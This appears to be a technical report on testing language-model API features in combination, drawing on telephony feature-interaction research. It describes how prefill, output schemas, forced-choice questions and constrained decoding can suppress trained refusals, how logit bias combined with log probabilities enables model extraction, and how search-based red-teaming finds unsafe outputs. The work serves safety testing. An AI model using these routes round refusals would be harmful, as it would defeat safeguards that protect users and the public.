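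Listing the resources that features use can reveal other conflicts. Household devices may compete for electricity or for a person's attention, and a smart switch may cut the power to a heater that another feature depends on. In the inventory, token scores are one such resource because one feature changes them and another reports figures derived from them.

The reviewer can also write down invariants, conditions that should hold whatever else is switched on. For a learned component, Kästner and colleagues propose a fixed set of test cases. For example, a self-driving car's traffic-light detector should recognise obvious traffic lights no matter which other components are active. The equivalent for an API is a set of clearly harmful requests that the model should refuse under every permitted combination of features. Passing these tests can't show that the model refuses everything it should,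 but a fall in the refusal rate when a feature is turned on is still useful evidence.

Experience in telephony suggests that even detailed models leave gaps. In *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, Au and Atlee (1997) modelled features as state machines and used a program to search combinations of them for conflicts. The program detected 11 of the 23 known interactions in a benchmark, and they hoped it would eventually detect 15. They had modelled only one of the benchmark's six services, ordinary telephone calls, and 15 of its 19 features.

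Writing a formal description is still useful in itself. According to Calder and colleagues, it forces the author to make assumptions explicit, and many researchers found that this exposed ambiguities. But the analysis can only establish facts about the description, which may not match the API. If an inventory wrongly records that log probabilities are computed from the scores before any bias is applied, the reviewer will approve an unsafe combination of features.

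### Published lists of causes

When two rows of the inventory share something, a catalogue of past interactions can suggest what might go wrong. The best-known is the benchmark that Au and Atlee used, which Cameron and colleagues compiled and the telephone research company Bellcore published. Reiff-Marganiec and Turner (2004), in *Feature Interaction in Policies*, say that research on interactions gained much of its structure after it appeared. Bredereke lists its twelve causes in their three groups:

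- **Violated assumptions** about naming, data availability, administrative domain, call control, or the signalling protocol.
- **Limited network support**, either because the customer's telephone can send too few signals or because the network's components can't tell each other enough.
- **Problems inherent in distributed systems**: resource contention, personalised instantiation, timing and race conditions, distributed support of features, and non-atomic operations.

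A feature that displays a caller's number relies on an assumption about data availability, which fails when the number is unlisted. Telephones can send few signals because they have only twelve buttons and a hook. Bell's calling card used the # button to start a new call, while a voice mail system used it to mark the end of a password, so a customer who called the mailbox with the card risked being cut off when entering the password. Resource contention occurs when call waiting and three-way calling both need a piece of equipment called a bridge, because each line has only one. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two events happens first. A non-atomic operation is one that something else can interrupt halfway.

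The first group deserves the most attention. Kolberg and Magill write that interactions most commonly occur because a new service violates assumptions built into the network or earlier services. Bredereke reports that when Kolberg and Magill checked the benchmark against a proposed new network design, several interactions were still possible because of violated assumptions or conflicting goals. Better equipment could add signals and bridges but could not make the features compatible. Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* also lists assumptions about technology, "which changes", among the common causes. These findings give API reviewers a good reason to spend time on the last column of the inventory.

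*The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems* (Keck and Kuehn, 1998) surveys a decade of research using what it calls the emergence level view, which groups interactions by the kind of source they have, such as a conflict between requirements or contention for a resource. Keck and Kuehn use this view to explain why no single approach can cope with the whole problem. A reviewer who reads two requirements together may see that they conflict but miss that two features need the same bridge. Cameron and colleagues' list is more useful for recognising a particular fault, but the emergence level view is better for judging whether a review relies too heavily on one method.

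When telephone companies began to offer APIs to outside developers, Calder and colleagues expected interactions in four places: among features of the core network, between the core network and the API's functions, among the API's functions, and among the outside services that use the API. A language-model service has the same four places if the model takes the place of the core network. A provider can inspect the first three by itself, but for the fourth it needs information about other companies' software. Calder and colleagues regarded responsibility for making separately supplied services work together as a fundamental and unanswered question.

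### How one feature defeats another

Nhlabatsi and colleagues distinguish causes from effects. They reduce the causes to five: overlapping preconditions, inconsistent requirements, conflicting goals, violated assumptions and resource contention. They also sort the effects into five types, which help a reviewer see how one feature might defeat another. Most of their examples come from the smart home:

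- **Non-determinism**: two features require incompatible actions from the same device at the same time, such as recording and playing back on one DVD recorder.
- **Negative impact**: both features run, but one undoes the work of the other. One opens a window for fresh air while another tries to keep the room at 25°C.
- **Invocation order**: the result depends on which feature acts first. A door that closes and then locks is secure, but if the bolt comes out first, the door can't close.
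- **Bypass**: one feature creates conditions in which the other no longer operates. A power-saving feature notices that the burglar alarm's siren uses a lot of electricity and switches it off.
- **Looping**: two features keep triggering each other. A cooling fan sets off the motion detector, which shuts the windows, so the room warms up and the fan starts again.

Reiff-Marganiec and Turner describe a simpler distinction that applies across this list. In a shared-trigger interaction, a single event sets off both features, as when an incoming call triggers both forwarding and blocking. In a sequential-action interaction, the result of one feature sets off the other, as when forwarding a call activates a rule that blocks forwarded calls. The reviewer should therefore look for features that act on the same event and also compare what each feature changes with what every other feature reads.

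Another example from Nhlabatsi and colleagues shows that features can break a confidentiality requirement without directly conflicting. Subscriber A pays to keep a number hidden. Subscriber B has automatic recall, which returns the last call without showing the caller's number, and itemised billing, which lists every number dialled. When B returns A's call, A's hidden number appears on B's bill. Recall and billing both work as intended, and the leak requires all three features. A reviewer who checked only B's telephone display would miss the leak, because the number appears in a record that the company keeps for another purpose.

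Features can conflict even when each one meets its own requirements. For example, an email group address forwards each message to all its members. If one member has automatic replies turned on, the reply goes back to the group, which forwards it again and triggers another reply, without end. Nhlabatsi and colleagues conclude that engineers sometimes need a separate requirement for the whole system. For the shop, one such requirement would be a daily limit on the total value of refunds, since each refund might be within the rules on its own.

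Nhlabatsi and colleagues also conclude that detecting an interaction that breaks a security requirement is no different from detecting any other, and that the difference lies in the harm it causes. This seems right for telephones and door locks, whose behaviour people can write down exactly, but it is too optimistic for refusals, for the reasons Kästner and colleagues give.

### Sorting the API cases

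These authors wrote about telephones, houses and email. None classified the API cases, so the assignments in this table are new, and some are debatable.

| Combination | Cause, after Cameron and colleagues | Type, after Nhlabatsi and colleagues | Location, after Calder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias and log probabilities | Violated assumption about what data customers can obtain | Invocation order | Between API features |
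| Prefill and trained refusal | Violated assumption about who controls the opening | Bypass | Between the model and an API feature |
| Structured outputs and refusals | Too few signals | Non-determinism | Between the model and an API feature |
| Structured outputs and citations | Too few signals | Non-determinism | Between API features |
| Structured outputs and health-data protection | Violated assumption about where data is | Bypass | Between an API feature and a safeguard |
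| Several strict tools in one request | Resource contention | Negative impact | Between API features |

The interaction between logit bias and log probabilities could also be classified as negative impact, since the bias undermines the five-token limit. Classifying it as a problem of invocation order is more helpful because it points to a remedy like OpenAI's, which kept the bias from affecting the returned log probabilities.

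A schema leaves no way to express a refusal, just as the twelve-button telephone left no way to send the extra message that the calling card needed. Bell added a new signal, pressing # for at least two seconds, and OpenAI similarly added a separate refusal field. Anthropic could presumably put citations outside the JSON text, but it has chosen to reject the combination of citations and schemas.

Anthropic's schema limits are an example of contention for resources. To protect the service from long compilations, Anthropic limits each request to 20 strict tools, whose inputs must match a schema exactly, and 24 optional parameters across all its strict schemas. Four strict tools with six optional parameters each reach the parameter limit, even though each tool looks simple and the request is far below the tool limit. The telephone network had a comparable rule. To prevent endless loops, a switch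 might allow a call only one database query. A customer's call-screening feature could use up that query, and the customer could then no longer order from a pizza chain whose single national number needed a query to find the nearest branch.

The missing watermark in some text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to classify. A non-default temperature violates some assumption of the watermarking method. This is a bypass if the setting stops the API from applying the watermark at all, and negative impact if the API applies the watermark but the setting weakens it. A few samples may be enough to test for a bypass, but to test for negative impact the provider has to measure how often detection fails.

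None of the API cases is a loop. That may only reflect which cases people have published, since agents that call tools and act on the results could trigger each other. Nhlabatsi and colleagues also found that none of the formal methods they reviewed could detect loops.

### Health data in an output schema

Every part of schema caching works as documented. Anthropic has to compile a schema into a grammar before enforcing it, and a complicated schema may exceed the 180-second limit on compilation. Caching avoids repeating this work. The cache's 24-hour period restarts with each request, so if a clinic uses a schema every day, the cached copy need never expire.

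Suppose the clinic wants the model to read incoming letters and name the patient each one concerns. To stop the model from inventing a name, a developer might list all the patients as permitted values in the schema. This is a sensible use of structured outputs, but Anthropic's protections for health information under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, apply to prompts and responses. They don't cover the patients' names in the cached schema.

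Anthropic's rule against health information in schemas therefore covers lists like this one, as well as fixed values and patterns that text must match. The information can appear in the messages, so the clinic could put the list of patients in the prompt, let the schema accept any text as the name, and have its own software check the answer against the list. The schema would no longer guarantee a listed name, but the software could catch one that isn't on the list.

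A similar exception applies to customers with zero data retention. Anthropic keeps none of their prompts or responses after it has replied, but it still caches their schemas for up to 24 hours.

The problem arises because the protection covers messages, but the schema goes into a separate cache and the developer has put health data in it. The list of active features does not show what the schema contains, so it will not reveal the problem. Ordinary tests will not reveal it either, because the request succeeds, the reply is correct and the schema works faster the second time. Like A's number on B's telephone bill, the data has reached a record that somebody keeps for an unrelated, legitimate reason. A reviewer could find the problem by checking, for every entry under "stores", whether each data safeguard covers that copy.

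Anthropic can detect the conflict between citations and JSON outputs from two settings, and the API returns an error before the model writes anything. The developer finds out at once, loses only the ability to combine the two features, and doesn't need to understand why they conflict to be protected. To block health data in schemas the same way, Anthropic would have to recognise it in text that developers write, which is much harder and would produce mistakes. Anthropic relies instead on a written rule, which protects patients only if the developer reads and follows it.

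### What compatibility lists leave out

Anthropic publishes a short compatibility list for structured outputs. JSON outputs work with batch processing, token counting, streaming and strict tools, and do not work with citations or prefill. Anthropic gives a reason for excluding citations but none for prefill. The list is a sensible starting point for a reviewer, but "works with" means only that the features function together, not that the combination meets a safety requirement.

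Anthropic puts the health-data rule under data retention, and explains under invalid outputs that refusals take precedence over the schema. Neither is on the compatibility list, so a reviewer who copied only that list into the inventory would record the harmless conflict with citations and miss both entries that concern safety.

Anthropic's note on the scope of the grammar is more informative than a list of compatible features. The grammar for JSON outputs applies to the model's direct reply, but not to tool calls, tool results or thinking, and it resets between these parts. The reviewer can infer from this that a schema for the reply doesn't restrict the model's reasoning, and that the model's inputs to tools need separate checks.

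OpenAI lists some of its restrictions by model, such as the one on log probabilities in GPT-6. This helps developers who have already chosen a model, while Anthropic's arrangement suits those who start from a feature. Weights & Biases publishes a request format that includes both logit bias and log probabilities, but for a secret model the reviewer would still need to know whether the returned log probabilities include the bias.

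Anthropic's list names six features, and a reader also can't tell whether the provider tested a missing combination and found nothing, considered it too obvious to mention, or never examined it. An inventory can distinguish these cases by recording, for each pair of features, the requirement at stake, the model and date of the last test, and the result, with the test fields left blank if nobody has examined the pair.

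## Choosing which combinations to inspect and test

Suppose an inventory lists 12 features that developers can turn on or off. They form 66 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both off, only the first on, only the second on, both on), for a total of 264 pair settings. All 12 features together have 2¹², or 4,096, complete configurations. A reviewer can read through 66 pairs but can't properly test 4,096 configurations when each one needs hundreds of requests.

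It therefore makes sense to start with methods that take little effort and save the more laborious ones for the combinations that look most suspicious. Telephone engineers called this first step filtering. Calder and colleagues found little agreement among the software-engineering approaches to feature interaction, but filtering came closest to a common framework. The European project P509 proposed three stages: filter the combinations, detect interactions among those that remain, and then resolve them. Neither P509 nor Bellcore, which had a separate process, published experimental results for its approach.

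### Inspecting pairs by hand

The quickest method is to compare two rows of the inventory and look for an event that triggers both features, or something that one feature changes and the other reads. At half an hour per pair, the 66 pairs among 12 features take 33 hours, and the 276 pairs among 24 features take 138 hours. The number of triples grows faster, from 220 to 2,024.

Inspection requires accurate rows and a reviewer with the right knowledge. It misses whatever the documentation leaves out and most interactions among three or more features. Calder and colleagues doubted that either manual inspection or simple testing could keep up with the growing number of telephone features. But they noted that many researchers saw automated methods only as a way to direct a thorough manual analysis. Reviewers may therefore need to inspect a shorter list of combinations at the end.

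Filtering also carries a risk, because nobody tests a pair that the reviewer has wrongly cleared. If the reviewer writes a short reason for each clearance, a colleague can check it later or reopen the pair when one of the features changes.

### Tracing shared data through the code

Where the provider has the source code, a program can do some of the inspection. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz, 2021) describes two such tools, FINCH and GOLDFINCH. GOLDFINCH looks for pairs of instructions where one writes a value to memory and the other then reads or overwrites that value. If the two instructions belong to different features, developers should examine and test those features together.

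One example comes from BusyBox, a collection of Unix programs with over 1,000 configuration options. Its file-listing program has an optional feature that sorts the files and another that lists the contents of subfolders. The second feature works correctly only if the first entry in an array is the start of a linked list. Sorting moves the entries, so the program never releases some of its memory.

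FINCH works on families of related products whose code already contains rules about which behaviour is wrong. One rule in an email program requires a message that arrived encrypted to stay encrypted when forwarded. The program breaks this rule if the recipient doesn't have the next person's key and forwards the message as plain text. FINCH learns from failures like this in earlier products and predicts which features will clash in a new one. It predicted all 19 known unwanted interactions in three product families. GOLDFINCH, which doesn't need the rules, found between 75% and 100% of them.

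A tool like GOLDFINCH could plausibly have flagged the combination of logit bias and log probabilities, since one writes to the token scores and the other reads them. Prefill and trained refusal would be much harder to flag. The provider's code shows that prefill adds text to the message list, but the refusal's reliance on its own first words is in the model's weights rather than in any line of code. Because the model reads all the text it receives, the tool would either link every feature that adds text to every other or link none of them. Comparing the features' goals is more useful in this case.

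### Checking every state of a model

Formal methods require more work. An engineer precisely describes each feature and the users and equipment around it, then states the properties that should hold. A program called a model checker searches every state the description allows for violations of those properties. If it finishes without finding any, the properties hold for the description in every case, which no number of tests can establish.

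The engineer can also leave out the properties and search for general signs of trouble, such as a deadlock, in which two features wait for each other forever. Calder and colleagues thought this might be better for finding interactions that nobody had predicted. They also described how hard it is to choose the right level of detail. A description with too little detail may not specify what a feature leaves unchanged, while one with too much implementation detail can produce false alarms.

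Model checking often involves too many states for the computer to handle. *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (Du Bousquet, 1999) applied a model checker called Lesar to 12 pairs of telephone features in a network of four users. Even the simplest pairs had more than 2,000 states and 17,000 transitions. Lesar ran out of memory or time on four pairs, and cutting the network to three users didn't help. Lesar found six interactions. A testing tool called Lutess found the same six, plus six more that were all in the four pairs Lesar couldn't handle.

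The computer had only 128 MB of memory. A modern machine would get further, but the number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of features. Lesar also proved one property that was actually false, because the description of the users' behaviour ruled out things that real users could do, and more memory would not have prevented this. When Lesar finished with a correct description, its results were stronger than those from testing because they covered every possible assignment of features to users, whereas Lutess needed a fixed assignment for each test.

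For a model API, this method suits the parts that follow exact rules. A provider could use it to show that no sequence of requests keeps a cached schema past its time limit, or that no tool can issue a refund without an approval. Refusals don't follow such rules, so the method can't prove that the model will refuse harmful requests.

### Integration tests and the telephone contests

Integration tests run the assembled system and check its output. They need a working system, a supply of inputs and an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether each output is acceptable. They miss any combination that nobody tries and any fault that the oracle doesn't detect.

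Two contests gave researchers a common set of telephone features for comparing tools. *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) describes the task for the 1998 contest, which was to use automated tools to find pairwise interactions in the features' requirements. Six teams entered, according to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000). They had five months to analyse ten features and then about two weeks to add two more.

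Lutess won the award for best tool. It tested a simulated network built from the specifications, not a real telephone exchange. A generator picked random but physically possible actions, such as dialling or hanging up, and an oracle checked for violated properties. The team tested 78 configurations of one or two features, which matches the 12 single features and 66 pairs in a set of 12. They ran each configuration through 10 to 20 sequences of 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

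The team reported 83 interactions. Judged against the organisers' list of valid interactions, 14 were invalid, and Lutess had missed another 19. (Du Bousquet gives the valid share as three-quarters, although 14 invalid reports out of 83 would leave 83%.)

Most of these errors came from the oracle. One feature, Teen Line, blocks outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team inferred that the subscriber should not pay for any calls during those hours, so Lutess reported a violation when a forwarded call added a charge. The organisers had never set that requirement. The missed interactions had a similar cause. Hanging up ends the call for most features, but with call waiting it may not. The informal descriptions did not define the end of a call, so the team wrote no property about it, and running more test steps would not have revealed these interactions.

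The way a test system combines features' outputs can also hide an interaction. For example, when call forwarding diverts a call to another telephone, a caller-display feature may still show the caller's number on the original one. One team first let one feature's output replace the other's in its tests. When forwarding had priority, its blank display message replaced the unwanted number, so the test did not reveal the fault. The team then merged the outputs and marked any contradiction as undefined, which revealed more interactions. An API provider can reduce the risk of missing interactions by logging each feature's output before the next feature changes it.

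The organisers of the Second Feature Interaction Contest, held in 2000, encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features as well as two. Kolberg, Magill and colleagues (2000) report in *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* that it attracted several submissions. The specifications had faults. The contest's corrections page (2000) shows that the voice mail specification didn't adequately define what should happen if a second call arrived while the subscriber was busy. With the deadline close, the organisers changed the feature so that it couldn't activate in that situation.

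Calder and colleagues say that the two contests uncovered unexpected interactions. This is encouraging because most other studies in their review tested tools only on interactions that researchers already knew about. The contests give less support to the idea that a tool can find every interaction, since even the 1998 winner missed 19 among 12 features that had written specifications.

### Seven configurations for twelve options

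A reviewer running integration tests has to decide which configurations to test, and combinatorial testing is a systematic way to choose them. In its simplest form, pairwise testing, the reviewer picks a small set of configurations, called a covering array, in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. The system allows all but two of the 36 possible combinations, and nine tests cover every permitted pair of settings.

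For 12 on/off options, seven configurations are enough. In this table, the letters are arbitrary options, 1 means on and 0 means off.

| Configuration | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
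| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

It is possible to verify the table without checking all 264 pair settings one by one. Configuration 1 turns everything off, which takes care of "both off" for every pair. In the other six, each option is off exactly twice, and no two options are off in the same two configurations. Take any two options:

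- **Both on:** between them they are off in at most four of the six configurations, so both are on in at least two.
- **Only one on:** since they aren't off in the same two configurations, each is off at least once while the other is on.

Six configurations offer 15 ways to choose the two in which an option is off, so the same design, with a seventh configuration that turns every option off, works for up to 15 options. In 1973, Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, proved that N configurations can cover every combination of settings for any two on/off options only if there are at most C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) options. This limit is C(5, 3) = 10 for six configurations and C(6, 4) = 15 for seven, so 12 options need at least seven configurations.

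The saving is large because each configuration tests 66 pair settings at once, but the cause of a failure isn't immediately clear. Configuration 2, for example, has eight options on, which make 28 pairs. The reviewer can narrow these down by looking at which configurations fail. If only configurations 2 and 6 fail, the only pairs that are on together in exactly those two are E with L and F with J. The reviewer can then test each of these pairs with everything else off. The cause may instead be one option being on while another is off, or a combination of three or more options.

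The method also needs a list of options, each with a manageable number of values. A developer can set logit bias to many values on any of thousands of tokens, so a column that records only "on" or "off" omits most of the possible settings. The reviewer has to choose a few representative values, and the test will miss a fault that occurs only at other values.

### When the API rejects a request

Suppose the API rejects any request that has both E and L on, as Anthropic's does with citations and JSON outputs. Configurations 2 and 6 would then return errors. Since these are the only two configurations with both F and J on, the tests would miss a harmful interaction between F and J. A script that only counts harmful replies would make this worse by recording the rejected requests as safe, because an error contains no harmful text.

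The five remaining configurations cover 233 of the 264 pair settings, or 88%. One of the 31 missing settings is the forbidden pair, and the other 30 are valid combinations that nobody has tested. The percentage is a useful warning because Qin and colleagues found, in experiments on open-source programs, that the proportion of value combinations a set of tests covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults. But the percentage gives every pair equal weight, even though F with J may be the one that matters.

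The reviewer can repair the plan by turning E off in configuration 2 and L off in configuration 6. That restores the test of F with J, but the plan no longer tests E on with A off or L on with K off. Two extra configurations cover those pairs, for a total of nine. Software for generating covering arrays can exclude forbidden combinations from the start if the reviewer lists them.

A test can fail to exercise a combination without producing an error message. A classifier may stop the reply before a later feature has any effect, or the model may answer without calling the tool under test. Du Bousquet's team had the same problem and added counters to record how often each telephone feature became active. For an API, the equivalent check is whether the bias reached the token scores, the schema limited the reply and the model called the tool. If any of these didn't happen, the result for that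 combination should be "not tested".

### How many times to repeat a test

In ordinary software, one run of a configuration often settles whether it contains a particular fault. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random and receives a great variety of requests, so a configuration may fail only occasionally. If its failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is 0.99ⁿ. This is 90% after ten runs and 37% after 100. It first drops below 5% at 299:

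0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

Observing no failures in 299 runs rules out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more takes 2,995 runs without a failure. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 runs to rule out the 1% rate. The reviewer should choose the plan before seeing the results.

At 299 runs each, testing the seven configurations takes 2,093 requests, while testing all 4,096 would take more than 1.2 million. Testing several configurations also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If all seven had a true failure rate of 1%, that chance would be about 30%. The reviewer needs about 490 runs per configuration to reduce it to 5%.

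The calculation also depends on what the runs contain. Sending one harmful request 299 times measures only how the model responds to that request. To learn about harmful requests in general, the reviewer has to draw them from the whole range that the safety requirement covers. Even then, the result is an average, and a person trying to misuse the model can pick the requests that work best and keep trying. At a failure rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

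### Measuring the interaction effect

Once a pair looks suspicious, the reviewer needs to know whether the combination causes the failures or whether one feature is responsible alone. This takes four configurations, with the same requests and the same version of the model in each. Write r for the failure rate:

interaction effect = r(both) − r(f) − r(g) + r(neither)

Suppose the model complies with 1% of a set of harmful requests when neither feature is on, 2% with f alone, 2% with g alone and 30% with both. (These rates are invented.) Each feature adds one percentage point by itself, so if the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 3%. The actual rate is 27 points higher:

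30 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 27

A large positive effect suggests that the provider can fix most of the problem by separating the two features. If f alone had produced the 30%, f would be mainly at fault, and forbidding the pair would achieve little. The effect can also be negative, when one feature suppresses failures the other causes.

A combination with an interaction effect of zero can still be unsafe, because the features' separate effects can add up to push r(both) over the safety requirement's threshold. The reviewer therefore also has to compare r(both) with the threshold to determine whether the provider must act. The interaction effect helps to show what kind of action would work.

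Another reasonable baseline is to multiply success rates, as *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) does. If an image classifier is right 90% of the time on blurred images and 80% of the time on dark ones, this baseline predicts 72% on images that are both, provided the two disturbances act independently. When failures are rare, multiplication and addition give nearly the same prediction. In the invented example, multiplying the success rates, with an adjustment for the 1% that fail anyway, also predicts a failure rate of about 3%. The predictions differ more when failures are common. If nothing fails without the features, and two features alone cause failure rates of 40% and 50% respectively, addition predicts a 90% failure rate for the pair and multiplication predicts 70%. A reviewer should state which baseline a reported effect is measured against.

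Small effects take many runs to measure, because the formula combines the uncertainty of four rates. With 299 runs per configuration, the effect of 27 points has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the interaction is clearly real. With the same number of runs, rates of 1%, 2%, 2% and 4% would give an effect of 1 point with a margin of more than 3 points. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 3,400 runs per configuration.

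### Whether pairs are enough

The case for pairwise testing rests largely on studies by Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They examined fault reports from several software projects to work out how many factors had to coincide to trigger each fault. According to Qin and colleagues, tests of every pair could detect more than 70% of the faults, and tests of every triple about 90%. A similar study found that six-way tests could detect nearly all of them. The 70% figure includes faults that a single factor triggers, so it doesn't mean that 70% of faults come from interactions between two features.

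Even for ordinary software, pairwise tests could miss more than a quarter of the faults. Testing every combination of three options is practical when there are only 12 on/off options. There are 1,760 ways to choose and set three of them, and a standard construction covers all of these in 24 configurations.

There is less evidence about language models. Arif and colleagues tested four image models and one language model, which judges whether two questions mean the same thing. For the language model, they replaced words with synonyms, added typing errors, and changed contractions and punctuation. They trained a program on results with one or two kinds of change to predict accuracy with three or four. It predicted average accuracy over groups of tests with an error below 7%, and it needed 60% to 80% fewer model runs.

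This suggests that testing pairs reveals a good deal about a model's average behaviour under larger combinations. It is much weaker support for relying on pairs in safety tests, because the models were classifiers and the changes were to their inputs, not to API features. An error of even a few percentage points would also be far too large for a requirement that allows 1% failures, and the largest error for the group of tests that combined three strong disturbances was about 11 points.

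Deliberate misuse weakens the argument further. The fault reports largely reflect what went wrong when people used or tested software, whereas an attacker looks for a combination that works and then repeats it. A single harmful combination of five features may be all the attacker needs, even though it is a tiny fraction of the possibilities. We therefore can't infer the share of attacks that will involve two factors from the share of accidental faults that do.

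An attack may also extend over many requests. Carlini and colleagues extracted a model's last layer using a pair of features, so a pairwise test plan would have included the right combination. But each response looked normal on its own, and recovering the layer required combining thousands of them. A test oracle that checked one response at a time for harmful text would have flagged nothing.

### Searching for the worst inputs

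In search-based testing, a tester uses each result to choose the next test instead of covering combinations evenly. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with combinatorial testing on applications built from language models. It describes each input by its style, its content and any noise, such as missing words or spelling errors. Eight characteristics with five values each give 390,625 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to test at five seconds apiece.

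STELLAR uses a process modelled on natural selection. It starts with 20 random combinations of characteristics. One language model turns them into written requests, the application responds, and another language model scores the responses. STELLAR keeps the combinations with the worst scores, swaps characteristics between them, makes a few random changes and tests the new combinations. It repeats this until time runs out.

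In the safety study, each method had two hours to find requests that made one of six language models respond unsafely. The combinatorial method covered four-way combinations of characteristics. STELLAR found more failures on all six models than the combinatorial method, random testing and an earlier tool called ASTRAL, and its failure rate averaged 2.2 times that of the best alternative. On GPT-5-Chat, the most resistant model, 27% of STELLAR's tests produced a failure. STELLAR also found the most failures in a second study, which tested assistants that recommend places to drivers.

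Combinatorial testing did better than STELLAR on the variety of failures found. The team grouped similar failures from all the methods and measured what share of the groups each method reached. Combinatorial testing reached more groups than STELLAR on four of the six models in the safety study, including Mistral 7B (90% against 82%), but slightly fewer on GPT-5-Chat (96% against 98%). Random testing did about as well as combinatorial testing on both measures, so covering combinations systematically brought little benefit in this study.

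The scoring model is a weak point. It achieved an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 would mean no errors, on a sample of 1,000 answers that already had safety labels. Sorokin and colleagues used the same model to guide the search and to count the final failures, so some of those failures may be scoring errors. The search may be especially likely to find such errors because it looks for bad scores.

STELLAR also varies what users write, with little attention to API settings, so its results don't show that search would beat a covering array at finding harmful combinations of features. Search relies on small differences in scores between inputs to decide what to try next. Changes in wording can produce those differences, but a harmful pair of on/off features may give no sign of trouble until both are on.

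A provider could combine the two methods, using a covering array to choose combinations of API settings and a search to look for the worst inputs under each one. The failure rates from such a search would not be comparable with those from the 299-run test. STELLAR's 27% on GPT-5-Chat is the failure rate among inputs selected because similar ones had failed, and the rate for a representative sample of requests could be much lower.

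## Testing whether output controls leave refusals intact

Several API features restrict how a model trained to refuse can express a refusal. Prefill fixes the opening of the reply, a schema limits its form, and sampling settings change which token the API picks at each step. These features don't alter the model's training, so the reviewer has to test them together with the trained refusal.

The opening of a reply matters because refusals begin so similarly. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, harmful requests from a standard benchmark, and 87 of its 91 refusals began with the same four words. They also cite an earlier finding that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of a reply.

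Whether a model will refuse seems to be determined before it writes anything. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. Given a request the model would refuse and one it would not, the classifier ranked the pair correctly more than 99% of the time on each of seven models. An output control may therefore block a refusal that the model was already set to produce.

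### Questions with no way to decline

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, studied what happens when a question offers no option to refuse. They wrote 300 harmful questions in Chinese, each with four harmful answer options, and translated them into English. They tested 14 models on these questions in seven formats, ranging from an open question to an explicit instruction to choose to demands for more detail. A reply counted as harmful compliance if it gave harmful help or substantively chose or defended one of the options, but not if it gave only the letter of an option.

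Most models refused the open questions but complied when they had to choose. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's harmful compliance rose from 1.0% to 31.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0% to 72.3%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 1.7% and 5.7%. On a stricter measure that counted only replies with practical detail, the average across the models rose from about 5% to just over 50% in both languages. Many models started refusing again when the format required a concrete procedure.

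The team then added a fifth option, a refusal, and left the four harmful ones in place. These are the rates of harmful compliance on the English questions:

| Model | Only harmful options | Refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

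Llama-3.1-8B picked the refusal option in only 2% of cases. In another third it ignored the options and refused in its own words.

The study is only indirect evidence about constrained decoding, because Chen and colleagues changed the text of the question and left the API's output controls alone. Every model could have written a refusal at any point, but most did not. A strict mask removes that possibility, so the problem could be worse under constrained decoding.

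However, much of the effect came from the harmful answer options, which an ordinary schema doesn't supply. When the team removed the options but still asked for an answer with an explanation, GPT-4o's rate fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. When the team tested four models with the same harmful questions but harmless options, the stricter rate fell to 2% or less, from between 27% and 71%. A schema with fields for an order number and a fault is probably less likely to weaken refusals than one with four harmful answers.

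It is also unclear why the refusal option works. A safety instruction in the system prompt brought GPT-4o down to the same 1.3% without a refusal option, so the option may work partly by reminding the model that refusing is acceptable. The seven formats differ in more than one way, and Chen and colleagues say they can't isolate a single cause. They tested only how-to requests in single-turn conversations.

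*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence, reporting that even ordinary programming-language grammars can lead models to write malicious code. Other researchers have used constrained decoding to enforce safety rules, so its effect depends on what the grammar permits.

The choice of test questions mattered as much as the format. Chen and colleagues also had three models write 300 Chinese questions each. On the set written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4's highest rate was 99.7%, compared with 5.7% on the handwritten Chinese set, and GPT-5's was 82.7%, compared with 1.7%. A reviewer who had only the handwritten questions would have thought both models were nearly immune. However, the generated questions may be vaguer or less clearly harmful, which could explain some of the gap.

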